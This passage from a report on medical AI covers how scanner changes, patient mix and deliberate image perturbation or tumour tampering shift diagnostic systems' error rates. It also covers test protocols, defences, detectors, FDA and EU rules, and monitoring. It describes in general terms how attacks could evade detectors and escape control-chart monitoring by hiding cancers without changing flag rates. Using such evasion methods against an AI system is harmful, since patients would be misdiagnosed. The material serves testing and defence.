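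The design of the simulation makes this weaker evidence of stable scores than it appears. When Mia disagreed with the first reader and no arbitration decision existed, the simulation used the second reader's original decision, which matched the first reader's in those cases. If both human readers had cleared a woman and Mia flagged her, the simulation therefore cleared her. An upward shift in Mia's scores would have increased arbitration without adding these women to the final false positives. The study is reasonable evidence that double reading can keep some shifts from changing final decisions, but not that the shifts are absent.

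### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

A change in the patients can have as large an effect as a change of scanner. Hundreds of American hospitals use software from Epic, a medical-records company, to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many patients reached a score of 6, the study's alert threshold, before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

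| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone could raise the share of patients with alerts, but it can't explain the 43% rise in the number of alerts, so more patients must have been reaching the threshold.

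The researchers did not measure accuracy, so these figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, since hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, which stopped any correct warnings along with the false ones.

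Later studies found problems unrelated to the pandemic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. At Epic's recommended threshold of 6, the original model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a specificity of 95.3% within a six-hour window, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found it better than the original at all four health systems, but the score at which it reached 60% sensitivity differed at each one.

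| Health system | Score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity at that score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 0.85 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 0.90 |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it, which may partly explain why the scores differ. Because the AUCs also differ, a new threshold can't give Michigan the same operating point as MetroHealth. The researchers suggest that the model is better at predicting infections that patients bring with them than the more complicated ones that develop in hospital.

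### What incident records contain

In the United States, device makers and hospitals report problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes reports about dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly overlooked abnormal rhythms and an ultrasound system that allegedly misidentified parts of a fetus.

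The most serious allegations concern TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were allegedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports are unconfirmed, and without the number of operations in each period, they can't show whether surgery became more dangerous.

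A report of a missed finding may also be wrong. Novyny.live's *AI in medicine is harming people*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, says that Medtronic reviewed 16 reported cases involving its heart monitors and accepted that the device had missed an event in only one. The company attributed some of the others to how data was displayed or to user confusion. This is the manufacturer's own assessment, so it doesn't settle whether the other reports were wrong.

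Recall figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had been recalled and 5.2% had adverse-event reports, both lower than the rates for other devices cleared by the same route. Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for comparable devices. Both findings could be true if AI devices are recalled less often overall but sooner after authorization.

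Low incident counts may also reflect poor reporting. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a study of medical devices in general that found late, incomplete and inaccurate reports led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency, which has lost key staff, was struggling to keep up with new AI devices.

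*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether MAUDE can capture the problems specific to AI. MAUDE collects reports of individual events, which makes a shifted operating point hard to detect because the shift is a change in a rate. If the London deployment had been live, each extra flag would have looked like an ordinary false alarm, and nobody would have had a reason to report it.

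These databases are also a poor place to look for attacks. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers MAUDE reports up to August 2024, sorts the reports into 27 categories of device problem, including one for software. These categories describe how a device failed but don't show whether someone deliberately caused the failure.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The evidence above comes from searches of the medical literature and news for FDA adverse-event reports, and it includes no documented case of a manipulated clinical AI input. But those searches did not cover hospitals' cybersecurity reports or look specifically for deliberate manipulation, so they are not good grounds for saying that no such manipulation had occurred by late 2026.

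### Why an attack could look like an ordinary error

Suppose an attacker perturbs a mammogram so that the software doesn't flag a cancer. The woman gets a normal result, and her doctors find the cancer a year later. They would probably treat it as an interval cancer, meaning one found between screening rounds. Such misses are common. When Kelly and colleagues tested Google's system on past images, it failed to flag about 920 of the 2,001 women whose cancers were found at screening or in later follow-up within 39 months. An attack that hid ten more cancers would have raised that number by about 1%.

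Reviewing the image after a missed cancer might not reveal the attack. A radiologist would probably attribute the miss to an ordinary software error if the attacker had perturbed the mammogram, or to a cancer that had grown since the scan if the attacker had erased the tumour. The hospital would need to suspect an alteration and have an untouched copy of the image to compare.

A deliberate false alarm is also hard to recognize. Most flags in screening are false, so a biopsy that finds no cancer is seldom a reason to investigate.

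Even if someone reported the error to the FDA, they could describe only what they had noticed. In a count from openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common problem term across all device types was an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or reading, with 250,506 entries, while "Computer Software Problem" had 10,231. The data are unvalidated and most of these entries have nothing to do with AI, but an undetected attack on a diagnostic system could plausibly be recorded under either term.

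An attacker who altered many images might leave a pattern, such as an unusual number of errors that benefit the same clinic. An investigator would have to compare cases to see it, which is hard to do with individual incident reports.

### Natural shifts compared with attacks

Data from two mammography studies show the earlier distinction between moving all scores together and pushing the two groups towards each other. If scores are normally distributed, the studies' error rates give approximate shifts in standard deviations.

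| Change | Healthy patients' scores | Cancer patients' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Philips instead of Siemens machines, Blum and colleagues | Down 0.95 | Down 0.91 |
| Tumours inserted or erased, Zhou and colleagues | Up 1.67 | Down 2.17 |

The studies used different software and different women, so only the rough size of the shifts is comparable. Per patient, the attack caused about twice as large a shift as the difference between machines did. Some laboratory attacks had larger effects, such as the one that reversed every prediction from the malaria model.

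An attack affects only the patients whose inputs somebody alters, while a new scanner affects everyone it images. If every alteration succeeded, an attacker would have to alter the images of 27% of the women with cancer to reduce sensitivity from the 90.5% on Siemens machines to the 65.7% on Philips ones. The same attacker would have to alter images from about 490 of every 10,000 women screened to match the extra flags from the newer Hologic scanner.

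Nobody can calculate the total harm from attacks because their frequency is unknown. On present evidence, a hospital has more reason to expect a damaging shift from its next scanner or software update than from an attacker. An attack could be the more likely cause at a clinic or insurer with a strong financial interest in particular results, and it certainly is for a patient whom someone has targeted.

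## Testing before clinical use

Kelly and colleagues had to raise the thresholds at both London services because the system flagged too many women on recent images. A test on recent images from the same scanners would probably have revealed the problem before the system was used on patients. Testing can also measure what an attacker could do, which ordinary use reveals only if someone attacks. The results depend heavily on what kind of attacker the testers assume and how many patients they include.

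### A test protocol

Six steps would show how far changed inputs move a system's operating point:

1. Fix the model version and the threshold, and record how the manufacturer chose the threshold.
2. State who could alter which input, what they know about the model, and which error they would want.
3. Measure sensitivity and specificity on unaltered cases that the developers have never seen.
4. Repeat the measurement under natural changes, such as different scanners, settings and image-processing software.
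5. Repeat it under attacks of rising strength, with separate attacks for hiding disease and for causing false alarms.
6. Report both errors at every step, with 95% intervals, for each site, device and patient group.

Testers choose the threshold first because one chosen on the test cases will appear to perform better than it does, which is a weakness of the Swiss mammography study. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds, hide test data from developers, and record which version of the model they tested. Resetting the threshold after each change would hide any movement along the ROC curve. Testers can still report a second set of results with a reset threshold, and the difference between the two sets shows how much of the harm recalibration could repair.

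The second step keeps the test relevant to the hospital by matching it to what each attacker knows and can change. A test for an insurer that runs its own model should assume that the insurer has full knowledge of the model. A patient who photographs a mole can only try different angles. Someone with access to the image archive can replace a whole file, so a test for that attacker has to include content tampering.

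The best way to test natural changes in imaging would be to scan the same patients on every machine, but the extra X-rays would expose them to more radiation. If a hospital keeps the raw images, testers can instead process each one with several versions of the scanner's software to measure the effect of an upgrade like the one in De Vries and colleagues' earlier study. For a language model, natural changes include new wording and a relative's reassuring remark. Testers should also repeat unaltered prompts to measure random variation.

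When measuring performance under attack, testers should count a patient as misclassified if any permitted attack turns the system's correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a system detects all 100 cancers in a test set, and two attacks each hide 20 of them, with no overlap. Sensitivity is 80% under either attack alone, but 60% if the attacker can choose between them for each patient.

Tests also need to account for answers that were wrong before the attack. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked cancer-detection models for CT, mammography and brain MRI. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% for CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% for mammography and from 92.4% to 7.65% for MRI. Each pair adds up to about 100%, which suggests that the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. An attacker trying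 to cause errors would leave existing mistakes alone, so the worst-case accuracy of all three models was probably close to zero.

If clinicians will use the software as an aid, testers also need to know how the clinician and software perform together. According to the FDA draft, the main evidence for image-reading aids usually comes from reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. Testers could include some attacked images in these studies.

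### How many cases are enough?

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the test have the disease, so adding healthy patients does not improve it. In the COVID-19 experiment, the attacked model detected 36 of 50 cases, a sensitivity of 72% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 83%. The model could therefore miss between 17 and 42 of every 100 patients with the disease.

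The model detected all 50 cases before the attack and missed 14 of them afterward. This would almost never happen by chance, so the experiment shows that the attack did harm. A small test can therefore show that a system is vulnerable even if it doesn't establish how vulnerable it is.

For an expected sensitivity *s* and an interval of plus or minus *w*, the number of diseased patients needed is approximately:

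n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ w²

| Expected sensitivity | For ±10 points | For ±5 points | For ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 140 | 860 |
| 72% | 77 | 310 | 1,940 |

At a prevalence of 1%, finding 310 diseased patients requires screening about 31,000 people. Testers usually avoid this by adding known cases from an archive. If those cases are typical, sensitivity and specificity stay valid, but testers have to recalculate the positive predictive value for the real prevalence.

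Testers can add stronger attacks without adding patients, because they can attack the same images repeatedly, but they need more patients for each group they assess separately. Estimating sensitivity to within ±5 points for every combination of four scanners and two age groups would take about 2,480 diseased patients. In its draft, the FDA recommends separate results for groups including those defined by sex, age, race, clinical site and equipment brand. It asks for enough patients to support a firm conclusion only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, and otherwise for reasonable numbers. A manufacturer might therefore follow the advice with a group as small as the 35 women with cancer on Philips machines, for whom the interval on sensitivity ran from 48% to 81%.

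Small tests are weak evidence of safety. If an attack fails on all 50 images in a test, it could still succeed on up to about 6% of patients (the usual approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of images tested). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images, with the attack failing on all of them.

### Defences and what they cost

Most defences against perturbation change the model or its input, so they can change the operating point on ordinary patients too. Testers should therefore set the threshold and run the protocol on the complete system with its defences switched on.

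Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled with the correct diagnosis, to the training data. Joel and colleagues attacked half the images in each training batch. They then compared adversarial training with a detector that removes suspicious images before they reach the model. Half the images in the test set were attacked.

| Accuracy on the mixed test set | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
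|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Combining adversarial training with the detector was better than the stronger of the two alone only for CT. The detector's figures exclude the attacked images it caught, but someone would still have to diagnose those patients. Joel and colleagues say that adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on clean images, but their mixed test set doesn't show by how much.

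Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure, as it did in Xin and colleagues' skin-lesion tests. A manufacturer that reported only accuracy could present a model as robust even if it missed almost every melanoma.

Input filtering tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) cleaned chest X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One attack reduced accuracy by up to 67%, and filtering improved it by up to 16%, so much of the loss probably remained. A filter that removes faint noise might also remove faint signs of disease, such as the tiny calcifications that sometimes indicate breast cancer. Testers should check for this by measuring sensitivity on clean images with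 and without the filter.

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so an attacker has to fool enough of them to change the result. An ensemble takes more computing time than a single model, and its combined score needs its own threshold. The protection is weaker when one perturbation works on many models, as the noise pattern did in Wang and colleagues' pathology study.

Certified limits, such as those from randomized smoothing, are mathematically proven, but the system has to classify each image many times. Noise strong enough to give a useful guarantee can also obscure fine detail.

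None of these defences is much use against a convincing forgery, because a filtered or certified model will still classify tissue as healthy where a tumour has been erased. A hospital needs to check where the file came from. A scanner can digitally sign each image, and any later change to the file invalidates the signature. Checking signatures doesn't affect the model's sensitivity or specificity. It can raise false alarms if the archive compresses or reprocesses images after signing, and it can't catch changes made before signing, such as a carefully chosen camera angle.

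### What recent detectors can do

The radiology detector that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska published in October 2026 adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's answer changes. It does this eight times and takes the median, to reduce the influence of an unlucky draw. It flags the image if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three models and four kinds of attack.

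On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. It did worst on a single-step attack on retinal photographs, catching 81.7% of the attacked images. These figures cover only images that the model read correctly at first and misread after the attack. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable when the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, since a failed attack doesn't cause one.

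The detector performed much better when the model's confidence was high. In a separate analysis of one chest X-ray model, which included failed attacks, the detector caught 98.0% of attacks on the 429 images that the model classified most confidently and flagged 1.8% of the clean versions. Subtracting these results from the published totals leaves 128 images that the model classified correctly but less confidently. For those, the detector caught about 80% of attacks and flagged 7% of clean versions. An attacker who prefers borderline cases, such as the dishonest dermatologist, would therefore face a detector that performs worse than its average.

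Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose ignoring the model's answer when its confidence is low, which would improve detection further. In this analysis, keeping only the 429 cases with the highest confidence would leave 31% of the X-rays for a clinician to read without the software's help.

The best noise strength also varied with the model, the type of image and the attack. A hospital might be able to adjust the detector to its own scanner, but it can't know which attack to prepare for. Joel and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023. Against one attack, their best detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammography and 90% accurate on MRI. But detectors did worse as the perturbations got smaller. They note that very small perturbations affect the diagnosis less.

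### Why attacks must be adapted to the defence

A defence can appear to work because the test attacks were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about a detector may find an alteration that both changes the diagnosis and avoids being flagged. Testers should therefore attack the whole system using knowledge of how the defence works, because a real attacker could learn this from a former employee.

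Testing with a weak attack can be just as misleading. In the malaria experiment, compression seemed to protect the model until the researchers used a stronger attack. Weak attacks can also make detectors look more reliable than they are. Ashraf and colleagues describe an earlier attack, successful on two models, that disguised altered X-rays and retinal photographs so that their internal features looked normal to a detector.

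Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, because random noise would destroy it. Noise does make an attack harder, but they report no attempt to build one that survives it, so the claim is untested, and their 94.8% result applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector. They acknowledge that the method would be weaker against a conspicuous patch added to an image, though a radiologist would probably notice one.

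The proof behind a certified limit covers every perturbation within that limit, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is the best reason to accept the computing time that certification requires, provided the limit is large enough to cover the attacks a hospital is worried about.

### Most alarms will be false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 has been altered and the detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 10,000 images, it will usually catch the altered one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones. The table compares this detector with one that has the average rates from the October 2026 paper.

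| Share of images altered | False alarms per altered image caught (99% and 99%) | False alarms per altered image caught (94.8% and 97.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 316 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on how the hospital responds to them. If a radiologist reads each flagged image without the software, the extra reading amounts to about 1% of all images, and in breast screening a radiologist reads them anyway. If every flag started an investigation into who changed the file, the hospital would soon stop investigating. Checking the file's signature would be a better first response because it takes almost no effort.

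The last row suggests that a detector would be more useful to an insurer or hospital that already suspects one clinic and checks only that clinic's images. If a tenth of those images were altered, more than nine in ten of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

For general screening, a detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% to raise only one false alarm for every true alarm. Proving that would take about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm, but the chest X-ray test set in the October 2026 paper had 624 images.

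### What the FDA asks for before marketing

American law imposes some binding cybersecurity duties on manufacturers, but most of the detail is in guidance. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), Congress added the duties in December 2022 as section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber says the section requires a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. If the required information is missing, the FDA can put the application on hold.

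FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends ways to meet these duties. The FDA issued this final version on 3 February 2026 to replace one from June 2025. Its recommendations are not binding.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalizing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. In the draft, "should" means a recommendation, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

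Much of the protocol above appears in the draft. It recommends testing on independent data, stating success criteria in advance and justifying the number of patients. It also recommends assessing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs, which would surely include a new scanner, and basing the extent of that assessment on the risk.

The draft is less specific about attacks. It names "model evasion", in which an attacker alters inputs to cause a wrong classification, and suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as possible defences. Its minimum list of security tests consists of fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and penetration testing, in which they try to break into the system. Neither measures sensitivity or specificity under attack. A perturbed mammogram is still a valid image file, so a system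 could pass a fuzz test and still miss cancers that an attacker has hidden.

Some decision-support software never reaches this review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
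- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms or heart tracings is a device, and software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption from FDA device regulation. A language model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from written notes might qualify if it explains its reasoning well enough. In that case, the FDA would not review how often fabricated notes lead to wrong suggestions.

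The FDA is still collecting opinions on products built on generative AI, which includes language models. It announced a discussion paper on 18 August, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every input such a product might receive, and proposes an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, similar to the silent deployment in London.

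In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks how to weigh under-escalation against over-escalation in software that directs patients to care. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured both of these triage errors in ChatGPT Health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether to accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be reasonable for natural changes, which affect many patients and may show up in monitoring, but not for targeted attacks, which monitoring can easily miss.

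### What EU law requires

The European Union has made accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity legal duties for high-risk AI. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules for image-based diagnosis as of spring 2025 and found that EU law requires an appropriate level of accuracy and disclosure of the measures used to assess it. International bodies mostly offer recommendations instead.

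Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to disclose accuracy and, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, specify which attack testers should use, or require manufacturers to publish sensitivity and specificity under attack. A manufacturer might therefore satisfy the disclosure duty by declaring only overall accuracy on clean images, without reporting false-positive or false-negative rates.

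In a related criticism, Parchmann and colleagues argue that the law permits a wide range of technical measures that differ in effectiveness, and that "robustness" means different things in different fields. They also doubt that any available measure can reliably protect a diagnostic system against altered images, so it is hard to say what full compliance would require.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act moved the start of duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include triaging emergency patients. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product.

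In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of EU device law that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. If legislators adopt that change, similar duties would have to come through device law instead. August 2028 is therefore a sensible date for manufacturers to plan around, but it isn't certain.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
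|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, US | Binding for cyber devices | List of software components and a plan for vulnerabilities |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, not binding | Recommended security design and documents |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft, not binding | Threshold explanation, subgroup results, robustness to foreseeable changes, two security tests |
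| FDA generative AI paper, August 2026 | For discussion only | Comments |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from August 2028 for most AI medical devices, unless legislators change this | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

None of these texts requires a manufacturer to report error rates under attack.

### Should error rates under attack be required?

Requiring manufacturers to report error rates under attack would let hospitals compare products. Without those rates, two manufacturers can both say they used adversarial training, as the FDA draft suggests, even if one model loses five percentage points of sensitivity under attack and the other loses fifty. Measuring the rates would take fairly little extra work, because testers can reuse the patient data from the ordinary accuracy test. The requirement would also discourage manufacturers from relying on defences that work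 only against outdated attacks.

The main objection to a standard adversarial test is that no realistic standard attack exists. With full knowledge of the model and a generous limit on changes, testers can drive the accuracy of many undefended models close to zero. If every product scores zero, the result doesn't help a hospital choose between them. A mild attack gives more varied results, but its strength is an arbitrary choice, and manufacturers would soon train their models to resist that particular attack. Content tampering is even harder to standardize because the result depends on the quality of the forgery. Nobody knows how often real attackers use any of these methods, so a regulator can't convert test results into expected harm to patients.

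This is a strong objection to setting a pass mark but a weaker one to requiring disclosure. Regulators could require manufacturers to report both types of error over a range of attack strengths, for attackers with and without access to the model. Independent testers could choose the attacks so that manufacturers can't prepare for them. Hospitals could then compare products tested under the same conditions, even if those conditions aren't quite realistic. They would have to understand that a product with good results could still fail against better attacks.

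Natural changes are a better basis for a pass mark because testers can take them from the scanners and software that hospitals use, which makes the test conditions realistic. A regulator could require a product to stay within a set margin of its stated sensitivity and specificity on every scanner listed in its instructions. Testing under this rule would have exposed the problem on Philips machines if the test had included enough women with cancer.

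## Monitoring and resetting thresholds after deployment

Testing before purchase covers only the scanners, patients and attacks that the testers thought of. After purchase, a hospital has to detect changes from its own data, some of which arrive years late.

### What a hospital knows, and when

The flag rate and the distribution of scores are available as soon as the software has run. In the London silent deployment, Kelly and colleagues measured a median of 18 minutes between a woman's scan and the software's reading, and about two days between the scan and the first human reading, so a hospital has to wait days to compare the two readings. Further tests show which flags were false, usually within weeks. Missed findings emerge last, and in Britain, where services screen women every three years, that can take until the next visit.

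Suppose the system in the worked example scores 200 patients a day, two of whom have the disease on average. It normally flags about 22. The daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a hospital that investigates counts more than three standard deviations above the average will investigate any day with 35 or more flags. If every score rises by 0.5, the flag rate goes from 10.8% to 22.5%, or 45 patients a day, and the count has about a 96% chance of reaching 35 on the first day. If the scores don't change, the same rule produces a false alarm about once a year.

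A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 78% takes far longer to establish. In 50 days the system assesses 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and misses about 22 of them instead of 10. The three-standard-deviation limit is 19 misses, so the count has about a 70% chance of exceeding it. The hospital also has to wait for the missed cases to become apparent.

The table gives rough figures for several changes. The third, fourth and fifth rows show three ways the hospital could try to detect the same change.

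| Change | What the hospital watches | Patients needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.5 | Flag rate | 200 | 1 day |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | Flag rate | 400 | 2 days |
| Only diseased patients' scores fall by 0.5 | Missed findings | 10,000 | 50 days, plus follow-up |
| Only diseased patients' scores fall by 0.5 | Confirmed cases among flagged patients | 59,000 | 10 months, plus further tests |
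| Only diseased patients' scores fall by 0.5 | Distribution of all scores | 480,000 | More than 6 years |

A new scanner that lowers everyone's scores also causes missed findings, but the hospital can detect the problem within days because the flag rate drops. A change that lowers scores only for patients with the disease is more dangerous because there are too few of them to noticeably change the overall flag rate.

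An attacker can hide cancers without changing the flag rate. Suppose a system flags 1,080 of 10,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 who have cancer. If an attacker hides ten of those 90 cancers and makes ten healthy patients' images look suspicious, the system still flags 1,080 patients, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The attacker gains little by adding the false alarms, because hiding the ten cancers alone would lower the flag rate only from 10.8% to 10.7%.

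### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that mark how far it normally varies. The daily count with a limit of 35 flags is a simple example. A hospital should set its limits from its own records, because counts vary with the weekly mix of patients as well as by chance, and limits that allow only for chance would produce too many false alarms.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so it can detect a modest change that lasts. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used one to monitor sensitivity. To detect a fall, the chart calculates:

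new sum = the smaller of 0 and (old sum + result − expected result + allowance)

The allowance stops small deviations from accumulating. Suppose a hospital expects 90% sensitivity, sets an allowance of two percentage points, and investigates when the cumulative sum falls below −10. Monthly results of 84%, 85% and 83% give sums of −4, −7 and −12, so the alarm comes in the third month, although no single result was low enough to trigger it alone.

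Kundu and colleagues simulated a stream of 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms each. After the hundredth batch, they added many more images from groups for which their model had lower sensitivity. *KAISEN (2026)*, a paper on fairness audits of clinical risk models, reports a simulation with 48 runs at each of three alarm limits.

| Simulation | Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Average delay | False alarms | Runs in which the chart detected the change |
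|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues, more Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women | 4 | 1 batch | 1 in 100 batches | Single example |
| Kundu and colleagues, more women aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 batches | 4 in 100 batches | Single example |
| *KAISEN* | 4 | 1.5 windows | 1 in 10 windows | 41 of 48 |
| *KAISEN* | 6 | 2.5 windows | 1 in 21 windows | 40 of 48 |
| *KAISEN* | 8 | 2.9 windows | 1 in 52 windows | 38 of 48 |

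At 200 patients a day, a *KAISEN* window of 1,200 patients would cover six days. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 would then reduce false alarms from one every two months to one every ten months, but increase the average detection delay from about nine days to 17. These delays leave out the runs in which the chart never detected the change, so the wider limit may be less favorable than the averages suggest. At the lowest limit, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 runs.

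The delays in Kundu and colleagues' simulation are shorter than a hospital could expect, because they assumed that the correct answer for every image was available immediately and tuned the allowance for the simulation. Their correct answers were radiologists' suspicion ratings, not biopsies or later diagnoses. A hospital could collect such ratings fairly quickly, but they would not reveal a cancer that the radiologist had also missed.

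Specialists compare control charts by average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions (2025)* criticizes most papers on AI-based charts for not reporting it. A hospital can't tell from a detection rate alone how often its staff would have to investigate false alarms.

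### Monitoring without diagnoses

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a type of control chart that needs no diagnoses, using past chest X-rays from two large British hospital groups. For each finding, such as a mass in the centre of the chest, they estimated how often the software should report it in patients of a given age and sex. The chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of the software reporting the finding had doubled or halved. They used simulations to set each chart's alarm limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%.

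At the site with usable data, the charts raised three alarms for one commercial product and one for another. These four alarms are hard to interpret because the researchers ran separate charts for many findings and for changes in both directions. Forty charts, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about two alarms by chance. The first affiliation listed on the paper is the company that makes the monitoring platform.

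Distribution tests compare all recent scores or inputs with an earlier set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each set that lies below each possible value and takes the largest gap. When every score in the worked example rises by 0.5, the gap is about 20 percentage points, which is obvious in a single day's scores, but when only the diseased patients' scores fall, the gap is 0.2 points, which is why detection takes six years in the table.

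A distribution test can also detect a real but harmless change. *A global log for medical AI (2025)* describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, used to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, a blood test for the enzyme LDH. The shift apparently had little effect on the predictions, since the paper suggests that the same change in a more important input could have affected them.

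The opposite failure, in which performance drops without an alarm, is more worrying. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation (2026)* describes a simulation in which a model's positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor that worked without labels reliably detected the drop. Monitoring the positive predictive value directly worked only if the true outcomes arrived soon enough. The alarm came several steps late when outcomes were delayed by a week, and never came when they were delayed by a month. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so a month's delay left almost no time to detect anything. It illustrates the problem well but doesn't show how late the alarm would have been in a longer run.

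### Checking individual cases

Reference cases are stored images with known diagnoses that a hospital runs through the software on a schedule. If unchanged software always gives the same file the same score, a different score means that the model, its settings or an earlier processing step has changed. This check needs no statistics and works from the first day. It can't reveal the effect of a new scanner because the stored images came from the old one. Regularly scanning a physical test object could help detect that effect, although test objects don't closely resemble patients.

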